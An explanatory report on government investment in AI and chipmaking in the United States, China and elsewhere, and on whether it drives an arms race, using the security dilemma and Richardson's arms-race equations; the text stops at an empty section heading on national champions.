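# State Investment in AI and the Risk of an Arms Race Between Rival Powers

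## What is state investment in AI, and when is a competition an arms race?

The United States government owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) valued that stake at about $24 billion in early November 2026. China's state AI fund put about $150 million into DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known AI model developers, in a funding round that TechCentral.ie reported in June 2026.

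State investment in AI is the use of public money or public ownership to support AI companies, chipmakers and the infrastructure they depend on. Governments give many reasons for it, including jobs, research and military strength, and often point to what a rival country is doing. The United States and China matter most because most of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) are American or Chinese. Critics fear that the spending contributes to an arms race. Supporters reply that the rival would spend anyway, so holding back would only mean falling behind.

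Such spending is a form of industrial policy, which is government action meant to strengthen chosen domestic industries. A 2024 essay collection from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, uses the term more broadly to include regulation and competition law. The institute warns against counting only programmes with AI in their name, because much of the support goes to inputs such as chips. When the United States passed its main chip subsidy law, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, AI was just one of the industries that stood to benefit. The law's connection to AI became prominent in 2023, after ChatGPT had increased demand for advanced chips.

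### The forms that public money takes

A grant is money the company keeps, usually on condition that it meets agreed milestones. A tax credit reduces the company's tax bill. With a 25% credit, a firm that spends $10 billion on a factory pays $2.5 billion less in tax. Officials do not have to choose the projects, and the cost to the public rises with how much firms decide to build.

The borrower repays a government loan with interest, so the subsidy is only the difference between the government's terms and the terms a bank would have offered. With a loan guarantee, the government promises to cover the lender's losses if the borrower fails, as the solar manufacturer Solyndra did.

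The state can also be a customer. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a primer from a Washington think tank, describes how government support for air mail in the 1920s helped a young aircraft industry grow, and how army contracts for bombers followed in the 1930s. Unlike grants, such orders give a company reason to expect that somebody will buy its product.

Some governments own the computers themselves and let researchers or start-ups use them. India offers its start-ups discounted time on a public AI system, according to the AI Now essays. But public computing is not always clearly separate from private industry. A pilot programme in the United States combined government supercomputers with resources donated by AI companies, and a publicly owned machine still needs chips from a private supplier.

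When the government takes equity in a company, it becomes a part owner. A tenth of the shares gives it a claim on a tenth of the profits and, depending on the terms, a say in how the company is run. Its stake in Intel is fairly passive. CSIS reports that the government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

How the state acquires its shares matters. If it pays cash for new ones, the company has more to spend and the public carries part of the risk. DeepSeek's registered capital rose when the state fund joined its shareholders with about 0.28%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Intel, by contrast, gave up its shares for $8.9 billion in grants it had already won, according to court documents reported in Stan's *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (2026). Counting both deals simply as "equity" will therefore overstate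 how much new money Intel received.

The US government also takes a share of what the chip designers Nvidia and AMD earn from certain sales to China, in exchange for allowing those sales. CSIS compares this income to the return on an equity stake. But no public money goes into the companies, so this is not state investment in the sense used here.

The Chinese state often invests in companies indirectly, through one or more intermediaries. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes layers of national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned enterprises and privately managed funds. Investors with state ties supplied more than 90% of the capital commitments that one data firm tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. These layers can make state ownership hard to trace. WireScreen (2026), a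 company that sells data on Chinese firms, found that 18 government bodies held a combined 18.1% of the Beijing company behind Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. None of the 18 is listed as a direct shareholder.

Layers also make double counting easy. The state AI fund has 60.06 billion yuan, of which 60 billion came from the third phase of the state's chip fund, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), so adding the two funds' announced sizes counts that 60 billion twice. It is also sometimes unclear whether a purchase is policy. The state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom bought into DeepSeek's second round alongside private companies, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The private companies presumably just expected a good return, and the operators may have too.

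### Compute and the chip supply chain

DeepSeek refused outside capital for years and relied on its founder's hedge fund. It changed course in 2026, partly to pay for computing capacity, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026).

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. To train a model, a developer feeds it data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, over and over, so that its predictions improve. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, most of it simple multiplication and addition that specialised chips can do in parallel. The total is roughly:

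*operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training*

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% of that speed for 100 days. It will perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. A country with slower chips can reach the same total by using more of them, if it can make or buy enough and has the electricity to run them. Running a finished model also takes compute, and the amount grows with the number of users.

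*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a country's AI power in much the same way, starting from its physical parts. Chips sit in cabinets, which sit in data centres. Growth stops when chips, electricity, water or skilled staff run short, so a country with many chips may still be unable to run them all.

The chips themselves come out of a long supply chain, and a handful of companies dominate each step of it.

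Making a chip starts with design, in which engineers lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. The American company Nvidia leads in AI chips, AMD is its nearest American competitor, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. Neither Nvidia nor AMD manufactures its own chips.

Chip manufacturers need lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it, and China cannot buy them.

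Fabrication, the manufacturing itself, takes hundreds of steps in a plant that costs billions of dollars. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates it. CSIS estimates that Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and judges that Intel, the only US-headquartered company that can make advanced chips, is not yet competitive with TSMC. SMIC, the largest Chinese manufacturer, has to use older lithography machines, which makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce.

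An AI chip also needs fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory, or it sits idle waiting for data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, lead in this memory, and the American company Micron is third. CXMT, one of the companies in which Chen found Chinese state money, is trying to catch up.

Data centres are the last step. They hold the finished chips and supply them with power and cooling. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the world's largest cloud businesses, and Alibaba leads in China.

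A step in the supply chain with very few suppliers is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it has power over everyone further down the chain. Most of the chokepoints in chips are in the United States or in places friendly to it. China controls chokepoints in other industries, such as rare earths. According to CSIS, it refines over 90% of the world's supply of these metals, which nearly every defence system needs. A government competing over chips can therefore build its own capacity where it is weak, or use a step it controls to hold back its rival.

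### What makes a competition an arms race

An arms race is a competition in which each rival builds up because the other does, and neither ends up safer for it.

In an arms race, each country raises its spending because the other does. Two countries can also raise their spending in the same years for a shared reason, without either reacting to the other. France, India and Japan have all put public money into AI computing, but they do not appear to be arming against each other. For India and Japan, the AI Now essays point to a wish to depend less on American cloud companies.

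An arms race also requires governments to be responding to a threat to their security. Nvidia and AMD drive each other to spend more, but they are competing for customers, who get better chips as a result, and neither company's success endangers the other. Governments can compete for economic reasons too. If one subsidises a chip factory and another responds with a larger subsidy to keep the jobs at home, they are in a subsidy race, which may waste a great deal of money but is not an arms race.

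A race to be first at a discovery also differs from an arms race, because it has a finish line. The race to land on the Moon ended with the first landing, and a competitor with no hope of winning such a race may as well stop. In an arms race, which has no set end point, falling behind is usually a reason to build faster. Competition in AI could have features of both if some level of capability gave the first country to reach it a lasting advantage.

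Clancy and Naugle suggest that ordinary growth might turn into an arms race when governments start basing decisions on their AI power relative to a rival's. Each side then has a reason to expand its own resources and to damage the other's, for instance by cutting off its chips or attacking its data centres. This is a hypothesis that Clancy and Naugle have drawn as a causal diagram but not yet simulated. One way to look for this shift is to check whether officials set budgets by their own needs or by the size of the gap with the rival.

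### The security dilemma

A government can end up in an arms race without wanting one. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of how this happens in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that feels insecure takes steps to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure what those steps are for, so it feels less safe and responds in kind. The first state then sees its original fear confirmed, even though both states may have wanted only to be left alone.

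Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Together these give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive measures look alike** | The most dangerous case: protecting oneself means threatening others, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but states can often make themselves safe without frightening others much |
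| **Others can tell them apart** | No dilemma, though an aggressor may still attack; its preparations give warning | The safest case |

The top row is worse because a peaceful state there cannot show that it is peaceful. If its neighbours could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, it could reassure them by building fortresses and no tanks. Since they can't, every purchase could have a harmless purpose or a threatening one. A cautious neighbour prepares for the threatening one, and its preparations are just as ambiguous.

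Advanced chips fit the top row well. They are an extreme case of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. The same data centre can train a customer-service chatbot in the morning and a system for picking military targets in the afternoon, with no change to the hardware. A satellite photograph will show the cooling equipment but not the program. Even inspecting the program may not reveal whether it is meant for attack or defence, since a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. It is much less clear which column AI belongs in, that is, whether it favours attack or defence.

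Unlike Jervis's tanks, most compute serves paying customers, so a new data centre is weaker evidence of hostile plans than a new armoured division. State investment can remove some of that reassurance, especially when a government justifies it by national security. CSIS describes the American equity stakes as arguably defensive, a way to avoid complete dependence on Chinese supplies, and officials in Washington may well see them that way. But a United States that no longer needed Chinese minerals could also put pressure on China with less harm to itself, and officials in Beijing can recognise this. Chinese spending on self-reliance in chips presents Washington with the same problem.

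### Three claims, and what would count against them

The fear that state investment leads to an arms race combines three claims that need separate evidence.

1. *The rival reacts.* One government's spending makes the other spend more than it otherwise would have. It would count against this if the supposed response was already in the budget before the programme it was meant to answer, if it followed domestic events such as elections or recessions more closely than foreign ones, or if spending stayed the same after the rival cut back. A speech that mentions the rival is weak evidence, because naming a rival is a good way to get a budget passed.

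2. *Development accelerates.* Public money brings more capable AI sooner. What matters here is additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the public money. The claim fails if companies with state support build no more than similar companies without it, or if the money goes to things that do little for frontier models, such as older types of chip. The DeepSeek stake shows why one should ask. The state fund supplied roughly 2% of the 50 billion yuan that, by the reports in AsiaOne, the company was set to raise in its first round, and private investors were eager to supply the rest.

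3. *Cooperation becomes less attractive.* The spending makes governments less willing to agree on limits, share information about accidents or accept inspections. Talks that continued or deepened while budgets rose would count against this. So would talks that broke down over something else, such as Taiwan. It is even possible that spending helps, because a government with a large programme has something to trade away.

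Any one of these can be true while the others are false. China could respond to an American subsidy by funding factories that make chips for cars and washing machines, which would be a reaction but would not advance frontier AI. Private investors could speed up development while both governments spent very little. Two governments could match each other's spending for years and still sign an agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they limited their nuclear missiles.

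## How much public money goes into AI and chips, and what does it buy?

### Grants, tax credits and shares in the United States

The largest American programme is still the CHIPS and Science Act. In August 2022 it set aside $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion in grants for companies that build or equip chip factories in the United States and about $11 billion for research. The act also created a 25% tax credit for the same factories, which Congress raised to 35% in July 2025.

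The credit may cost more than the grants because it has no ceiling. The Congressional Budget Office first expected it to cost about $24 billion over ten years. But CSIS puts private investment in American chipmaking since the act at over $450 billion. If half of that qualified at the original 25% rate, the Treasury would give up about $56 billion.

Only part of this money has much to do with AI. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded most of the grants, including up to $7.86 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC's plants in Arizona, about $6.2 billion for Micron and about $4.7 billion for Samsung. Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries each won more than a billion dollars, mostly for older types of chips used in cars and industrial equipment.

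Companies receive these grants in instalments as they meet milestones, and by the summer of 2025 Intel had collected only $2.2 billion. On August 22 it agreed to sell the government 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. About $5.7 billion of that was the unpaid part of Intel's CHIPS Act grant, and the other $3.2 billion came from a Pentagon programme for secure chips. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the government got about two-thirds of the shares at once. The rest are in escrow until Intel meets milestones in the Pentagon programme.

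Intel got no more money than Washington had already promised it, but got it sooner and with fewer conditions. According to Stan, Intel's lawyers count the immediate release of the grants among the terms the board won. The government also gave up its right, under the grant for the first $2.2 billion, to reclaim that money or share in the profits. This makes the shares a weaker tool than the grants they replaced, at least for getting factories built, because the government can no longer withhold milestone payments if construction stops.

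Intel did not ask for the deal either. Its board minutes describe the proposed economic terms as unattractive, and a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's chief financial officer not to treat the offer as a negotiation. A shareholder is suing over the deal, and a hearing is due on December 10, 2026.

The government's stake in Intel has been a good investment on paper. Roytburg valued it at $42 billion in July 2026, and by early November it was still worth about $24 billion, based on Phillips's figures. But Intel gets no money from a higher share price unless it sells new shares, and taxpayers realize the gain only when the government sells its stake.

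Later deals have been much smaller. *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder in 26 Companies* (Moe On Margin, 2026), an investor's blog post that draws on official releases, lists a December 2025 stake in xLight, a start-up developing a laser light source for chipmaking machines. The Commerce Department offered xLight up to $150 million. On May 21, 2026, the department announced stakes in nine quantum computing companies. Quantum computers work on different principles from the chips that train AI models, and no developer has used them to build a frontier model. Roytburg describes the nine deals as closer to term sheets, which set out what the parties intend, than to signed contracts.

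The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, keeps the fullest public count. CFR's *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* had $26.7 billion in thirty deals by July 2026. (The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts companies instead of deals and leaves out the government's development bank, so the two tallies will not match.)

The $26.7 billion is not a measure of spending on AI. About a third of it went to Intel, which was already due to receive that money as grants. Mining is another large part, with nine of the first sixteen deals in critical minerals, according to CFR's *How the Government Invests*. As of July, none of the recipients was a developer of frontier models.

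### The proposed stakes in OpenAI and its competitors

In early June 2026, President Trump said the US government might take stakes in AI developers and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". By July, OpenAI was reportedly in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company (The Irish Times, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly also suggesting that the other leading AI companies each give 5% (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). PYMNTS reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

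No transfer of shares appears to have followed. Even a completed transfer would give the government ownership without giving the companies any funding. If a company worth $1 trillion donated 5% of its shares, the government would hold $50 billion on paper, and the company would have no more money for chips than before. The motives also seem to be mostly domestic. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) links the idea to scrutiny in Washington over the misuse of advanced models and over whether ordinary Americans would gain from the industry's high valuations.

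### China's funds

China's central government began earlier and bought shares from the start. In 2014 it created a national fund for the chip industry, the "Big Fund", with 138.7 billion yuan. It added a second phase of 204.1 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024, after the first American controls on advanced chips. *Subsidising the Chokepoint* (Martín Espejo, 2026) puts the total at about 687 billion yuan, or $98 billion. The fund has bought shares in companies such as the chip manufacturer SMIC and the memory maker Yangtze Memory.

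This $98 billion is about two and a half times the $39 billion in CHIPS Act grants, but the true ratio of Chinese to American chip subsidies could be well above or below that. A grant is gone once the government has paid it, while the Big Fund owns shares that it can sell, sometimes at a profit. The subsidy in an equity purchase is only whatever the state pays above what a private investor would have paid. The fund also spreads its purchases over many years. But the $98 billion excludes the tax breaks, cheap land, bank loans and local government money that Chinese chipmakers receive.

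Much less public money has gone directly to the companies that build China's models. The national AI fund put 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek in June 2026, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. If that bought the stake of about 0.28% shown in DeepSeek's registry entry, the company was worth about 357 billion yuan, or $53 billion. Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, gives a valuation of more than $50 billion, so the 1 billion yuan figure is probably right.

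The terms of the stake were more unusual than its size. The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) reported that the other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. They got a claim on profits but no votes, and they cannot sell for five years. The state fund reportedly invested directly, with voting rights and no such lock-up. Still, the fund will have little influence with 0.28% of the votes in a company whose founder was reportedly putting 20 billion yuan of his own into the same round. Officials have stronger ways to influence DeepSeek than voting as a shareholder.

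DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October 2026. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* counts some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. Without a sum for each investor, it is hard to tell whether DeepSeek needed the state's money. If the state supplied 2% of the round, as it did in June, DeepSeek could easily have done without it, but that would be much less clear if the state supplied half.

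The state's share of private-equity commitments rose from just under 79% in 2021 to over 90% in 2025, but this does not by itself show that public spending grew. A share can also rise because the rest of the market shrinks, and Chen describes Western venture capital and private Chinese wealth as retreating. For example, if the state committed 79 billion yuan in both years while private investors cut their commitments from 21 billion to 9 billion, the state's share would rise to about 90% with no increase in public money. The figure also leaves out what large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent spend from their own profits, which provide much of the money for Chinese AI.

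Chinese cities subsidise computing as well. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing has committed 100 million yuan a year to firms that work with large AI models, and that Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar schemes. Assuming each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, Beijing's money would rent about 840 chips for a year. A training run on 100,000 chips for 100 days would cost more than thirty times as much. Subsidies of this size can help a start-up adapt an existing model but cannot pay for a new frontier model.

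### Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf

Other governments have announced sums that look just as large, but they cover quite different things. The table gives the amounts that the governments and funds announced, except for the European state aid figure, which comes from Martín Espejo.

| | Main sums | What the sums cover |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | €43 billion under the European Chips Act (2023); €20 billion for very large AI data centres (2025); over €37 billion in approved state aid | The €43 billion is a target for public and private investment together, with only about €3.3 billion from the EU budget. The state aid comes from national governments and also covers batteries and hydrogen. |
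| **Japan** | At least 10 trillion yen, or about $65 billion, for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 (announced 2024) | Subsidies, public investment and loan guarantees. The new chipmaker Rapidus had won about 1.7 trillion yen by spring 2025. |
| **India** | 760 billion rupees for chips (2021); about 104 billion rupees for AI (2024) | The chip money pays up to half the cost of a plant. The AI money, about $1.25 billion over five years, goes partly to shared computing. |
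| **United Arab Emirates** | The Abu Dhabi fund MGX (2024), which aims to manage $100 billion | Stakes in AI companies and data centres, many of them American. The $100 billion is an ambition for the fund's size. |
| **Saudi Arabia** | The state-owned AI company Humain (2025), which has planned a $10 billion venture fund | Data centres in Saudi Arabia and stakes in foreign companies. |

Japan's programme most resembles the American and Chinese ones, since most of the money is public and goes to companies that make chips in Japan. The European total depends on private companies that may never invest.

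The Gulf funds, by contrast, buy into companies abroad, both for the returns and to secure access to the technology. Their money can speed up American AI while counting as Emirati or Saudi state investment, so a table of spending by country will not show which country's AI industry receives it.

### Public money beside private money

All these sums look small beside what private companies spend. In its securities filing of November 2, 2026, which Fortune reported, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That one company's commitments are seventeen times what Congress set aside for chips in 2022 and nine times the three phases of the Big Fund combined.

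Anthropic will spend the $895 billion over many years, and only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep lending. Some of that money will also appear in the accounts of the cloud companies that build data centres for Anthropic, so adding its commitments to their spending would count some money twice. But even a tenth of the commitments would be more than the CHIPS Act appropriation. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025.

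Private spending also exceeds public spending in China, but by a smaller margin. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The third phase of the state-backed Big Fund is 344 billion yuan, which is meant to support the whole chip industry.

Governments are also fairly small customers of AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion.

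Congress appropriated no money for Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion worth of AI data centres in the United States, though people often mistake it for a government programme because President Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025. The US government offered help with permits and electricity. The first investors were OpenAI, the Japanese company SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, with SoftBank responsible for the finances and OpenAI for the operations. The largest clearly public investment in this original group came from Abu Dhabi, through MGX.

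Stargate does get some help from American taxpayers, but below the federal level. The city of Abilene, Texas, agreed to waive most of the property tax on the first site. Many states also exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Texas's state rate is 6.25%, so a company that buys $10 billion worth of chips and servers for a qualifying data centre there saves $625 million. That is more than four times what Washington offered xLight, and neither CFR's count nor the CHIPS Act totals include it. State tax codes are probably a better place than equity deals to start measuring how much public money reaches American AI developers.

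### Did the subsidies change what companies built?

The size of a subsidy does not tell us its additionality. A simple way to think about this is to compare what a factory costs with what it is worth to the company that would build it. The subsidy makes the difference only when:

*worth to the company < cost ≤ worth to the company + subsidy*

Suppose a factory costs $10 billion and qualifies for a $2.5 billion subsidy. If the company thinks the factory is worth $11 billion, it would build without the subsidy, so the public money only adds to its profit. If it thinks the factory is worth $8 billion, it will build only with the subsidy. At $6 billion, it won't build even with the subsidy. Officials can rarely tell these cases apart in advance, because every applicant has a reason to say it needs the money.

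Intel's planned plant at Magdeburg in Germany turned out to be the last case. It was to cost €30 billion, of which the German government had pledged nearly €10 billion. Intel cancelled it in July 2025, along with a €4.6 billion assembly plant in Poland. Intel's manufacturing business lacked customers, which the subsidy would not have changed, and the company no longer thought the Magdeburg plant was worth even the €20 billion or so that it would have had to pay itself.

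The Ohio plants are a less clear failure. Intel first planned to start production there in 2025, and Martín Espejo reports that it has delayed this to 2030–31 despite its $7.86 billion in grants. Since Intel has not abandoned the site, the subsidy may yet produce a factory that would not otherwise exist, but the plants cannot contribute to AI in 2026.

TSMC's investment in Arizona has gone much better, but it is unclear whether the subsidy was needed. The company won its $6.6 billion grant for a plan to invest $65 billion. In March 2025 it raised the plan to $165 billion without a further grant, while the Trump administration was threatening tariffs on imported chips. The first grant may have paid for the hard part, finding out whether TSMC could run an advanced plant in America at all. Or customers and tariffs might have brought the company there anyway. The later plants are also subsidized,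 because the tax credit applies to them too.

Industry-wide spending is better evidence that the act changed something. Construction spending on American computer and electronics factories rose several-fold within about two years. Chip companies had been building their advanced plants in Asia for decades, and it is hard to believe that so many would have changed course at once without the money.

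That is additionality for the United States, but some of these factories would otherwise have been built in other countries. A plant in Arizona that makes AI chips TSMC would otherwise have made in Taiwan does not increase the world's supply of compute. It does mean American companies would still have some supply if a war or blockade closed the Taiwanese plants. A government can reasonably pay for that insurance, but it should not count as faster AI development.

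A public stake can also attract other investors. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel in September 2025, a few weeks after the government's deal, and CSIS thinks the government's stake may partly explain the improvement in Intel's finances. If so, converting old grants into shares brought in new money after all. The timing fits this explanation, but Nvidia also had a business reason to invest, because the two companies planned to develop chips together.

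China's results in chips are uneven. In one of the worst cases, HSMC, a Wuhan company backed by local officials, planned to spend about 128 billion yuan on advanced manufacturing but collapsed without making any chips for sale. Yet by 2023 SMIC, which the Big Fund supported, was making fairly advanced processors for Huawei's phones without access to the best lithography machines.

Martín Espejo contrasts chips with China's success in clean energy, where hundreds of domestic firms competed fiercely, suppliers set up nearby and production grew very quickly. Subsidies there supported a process that was already driving costs down. The chip industry lacked many of these conditions, and huge sums produced more modest results.

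Much of China's advanced chip manufacturing probably would not exist without state support, even though its results have been modest. Before the American export controls, most Chinese AI companies could buy better chips from Nvidia, so private investors had little reason to fund a worse domestic substitute. By contrast, TSMC's Arizona plants are a clear technical success, but it is less clear how many of them needed public money.

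Subsidies for computing time may also fail to benefit the people the government wants to help. Qian and colleagues study whether such a subsidy leaves consumers better off, using a mathematical model of three companies that each act in their own interest. One company owns a large AI model. The other two compete for customers and pay the first to fine-tune its model, that is, to train it further on their own specialised data.

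In the model, the subsidy works only when computing or data preparation is already fairly cheap. Governments, however, usually justify such subsidies by citing the high cost of computing. The company that owns the AI model sets the price of fine-tuning, so a cut in its costs may not lower the price equally for the other two companies. The subsidy can also raise the profits of all three. As chips get cheaper, a subsidy that was useless at first may start to work.

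The result concerns consumers and fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether subsidies speed up the development of frontier models. But it applies quite well to programmes like Beijing's, which may improve a legal or medical assistant built on somebody else's model if computing is cheap enough by then.

### How much faster can this have made frontier AI?

A rough calculation helps here. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Take the lower figure, and suppose that a developer with more compute simply reaches each level earlier. Then:

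*years gained = ln(1 + extra compute) ÷ ln(4)*

where *ln* is the natural logarithm and the extra compute is a fraction of what the developer would have had anyway. With 10% more compute, a developer would be about 25 days ahead. Doubling its compute would put it half a year ahead. Compute is not the only thing that matters, so these figures give only an idea of the scale.

Public money probably gives US AI developers a lead of days or weeks. If the Texas tax exemption applied to everything a developer spends, the developer could buy 6.25% more equipment for the same money, which would give it a lead of about 16 days. Federal grants have contributed even less to today's models, because Intel's new plants in Ohio are not running and TSMC's Arizona output partly replaces chips from Taiwan. The equity deals had not funded any frontier developer by July 2026. CHIPS Act factories could matter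 more in the 2030s if chip production is the main constraint on developers then.

The American figure could be too low because it leaves out any effect of expected government rescues. Banks may lend more for data centres if they think the government would rescue a large AI company in trouble. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of a federal backstop for the industry's borrowing but soon withdrew it, and the White House's AI adviser said there would be no bailout. A promise of rescue costs the government nothing until a company needs it, so no count of public spending would include it. Private commitments are so large that even a small effect on lenders could outweigh the grants.

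Public money in Europe, Japan and India has so far done little to advance frontier AI, mainly because most of it supports chip plants still under construction or computers too small for the largest training runs. Gulf money may have done more by funding American developers, though they had many other investors to choose from.

In China, the estimated effect of state money differs greatly between direct and indirect funding. The national fund invested 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek, about 2% of the company's first funding round. If DeepSeek spent the whole round on compute and nobody else would have supplied that 2%, the state's money put it about five days ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

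State investment can also advance AI indirectly, through the chip industry. For years this also had almost no effect, because Chinese developers trained on American chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia chips, a decade after the Big Fund began. Domestic chips matter more now that the best American ones are hard to get. If Chinese developers would have only half as much compute without domestic chips, and if those chips exist because of the state, then public money has advanced China's frontier by about half a year. Both conditions are uncertain, and the first may overstate how much developers depend on domestic chips. Even so, chip funding in China is the only state investment in either country that could plausibly have moved the frontier by months.

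## Why might one state's spending lead its rival to spend more?

Two theories that predate today's AI industry explain why governments might match each other's spending. In the first, a government spends because it fears its rival. In the second, it spends so that its own companies earn profits that would otherwise go to foreign ones. Either motive can lead to large budgets on both sides, but the theories differ on how allies behave and what happens when one side cuts back.

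### Fear: Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker, served with an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. There are two states, with arms levels x and y:

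*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = lx − by + h*

In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which the first state's arms grow. The term ky is its reaction to the rival's arms, so a larger k means it adds more for each unit the rival has. The term −ax is fatigue, which slows growth because arms cost money and a larger stock is harder to maintain. The term g is grievance, which covers whatever would make the state arm even against a rival with no arms. It can be negative if the state is content. In the second equation, l, b and h have the same meanings for the second state.

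Richardson left open what x and y measure. For AI, they can be each state's yearly public spending on chips and computing, in billions of dollars. If a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10, spending stops changing when both right-hand sides are zero, which gives x = 0.5y + 10 and y = 0.5x + 10. Each of these equations is a reaction function, which gives one state's spending for each level of its rival's spending. Both equations hold only when each state spends $20 billion. Either state would spend $10 billion if the other spent nothing, so half of each state's spending is a reaction to its rival's.

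Now raise g to 20, perhaps because a new government in the first state wants chip factories for the jobs. If the rival stood still, the first state would go from 20 to 30. But the rival answers 30 with 25, the first state answers 25 with 32.5, and the steps get smaller until the two reach about 33.3 and 26.7. The second state ends up spending a third more, although nothing about its own costs or grievances has changed. The general formulas for the resting point are:

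*x = (bg + kh) ÷ (ab − kl)  and  y = (lg + ah) ÷ (ab − kl)*

The two states settle there only if ab is greater than kl, that is, if fatigue outweighs reaction. If k = l = 1.1 and everything else stays as it was at the start, each state is content only when it spends a tenth more than its rival, plus 10, which they can't both do at once. Starting from 20 each, their spending rises to about 98 each after five years and 226 after ten, and the yearly increase keeps growing. Richardson thought such growth could end in war, and Smith adds that it could, in principle, end in bankruptcy instead.

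In this model, as in the security dilemma, a runaway race does not require hostile states. If g and h are both −10, so that each side is satisfied, but k and l are still 1.1, there is an unstable balance at 100 each. At 99 each the two states disarm, and at 101 each they race. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is "really only defensiveness".

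The same notes describe a variant in which each state reacts to the gap between the two levels, so that K(y − x) replaces ky. This version always settles, because catching up removes the motive to spend more while the cost remains. With the starting values for a, b, g and h, both states settle at 10 however strongly they react. Since arms races do occur, Richardson concluded that this kind of rivalry could not fully explain them. At least in these equations, a government that wants to close a gap is therefore less dangerous than one that wants to stay ahead by a fixed proportion.

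Richardson tested the equations on the years before 1914. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increase grew almost linearly with the total, as the equations imply. He also included trade by defining x as a state's military budget minus its exports to the other side. He estimated that goodwill between the alliances would have offset about £195 million of military spending, slightly less than they were spending when the race began. If Richardson was right about trade, the United States and China could make each other feel less safe by trading less, even if neither changed its military budget.

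The fit is less impressive than it looks, since the line runs through only four points. More importantly, Smith points out that different causes can produce the same curve. Budgets would also rise together if arms manufacturers and generals in each country pushed for more money regardless of what the other side did, or if both countries were responding to a third. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, considered the action-reaction account of weapons programmes highly dubious and traced the programmes mainly to domestic causes.

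Some states have certainly based their military spending on their rivals'. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a navy as large as the next two combined. Indian and Pakistani military spending followed a fairly steady action-reaction pattern from 1962 until about 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both countries became nuclear powers. However, most reviews of the research find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. These equations are more useful for working out what a reaction would do than for showing that one exists.

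### Profit: subsidising a national champion

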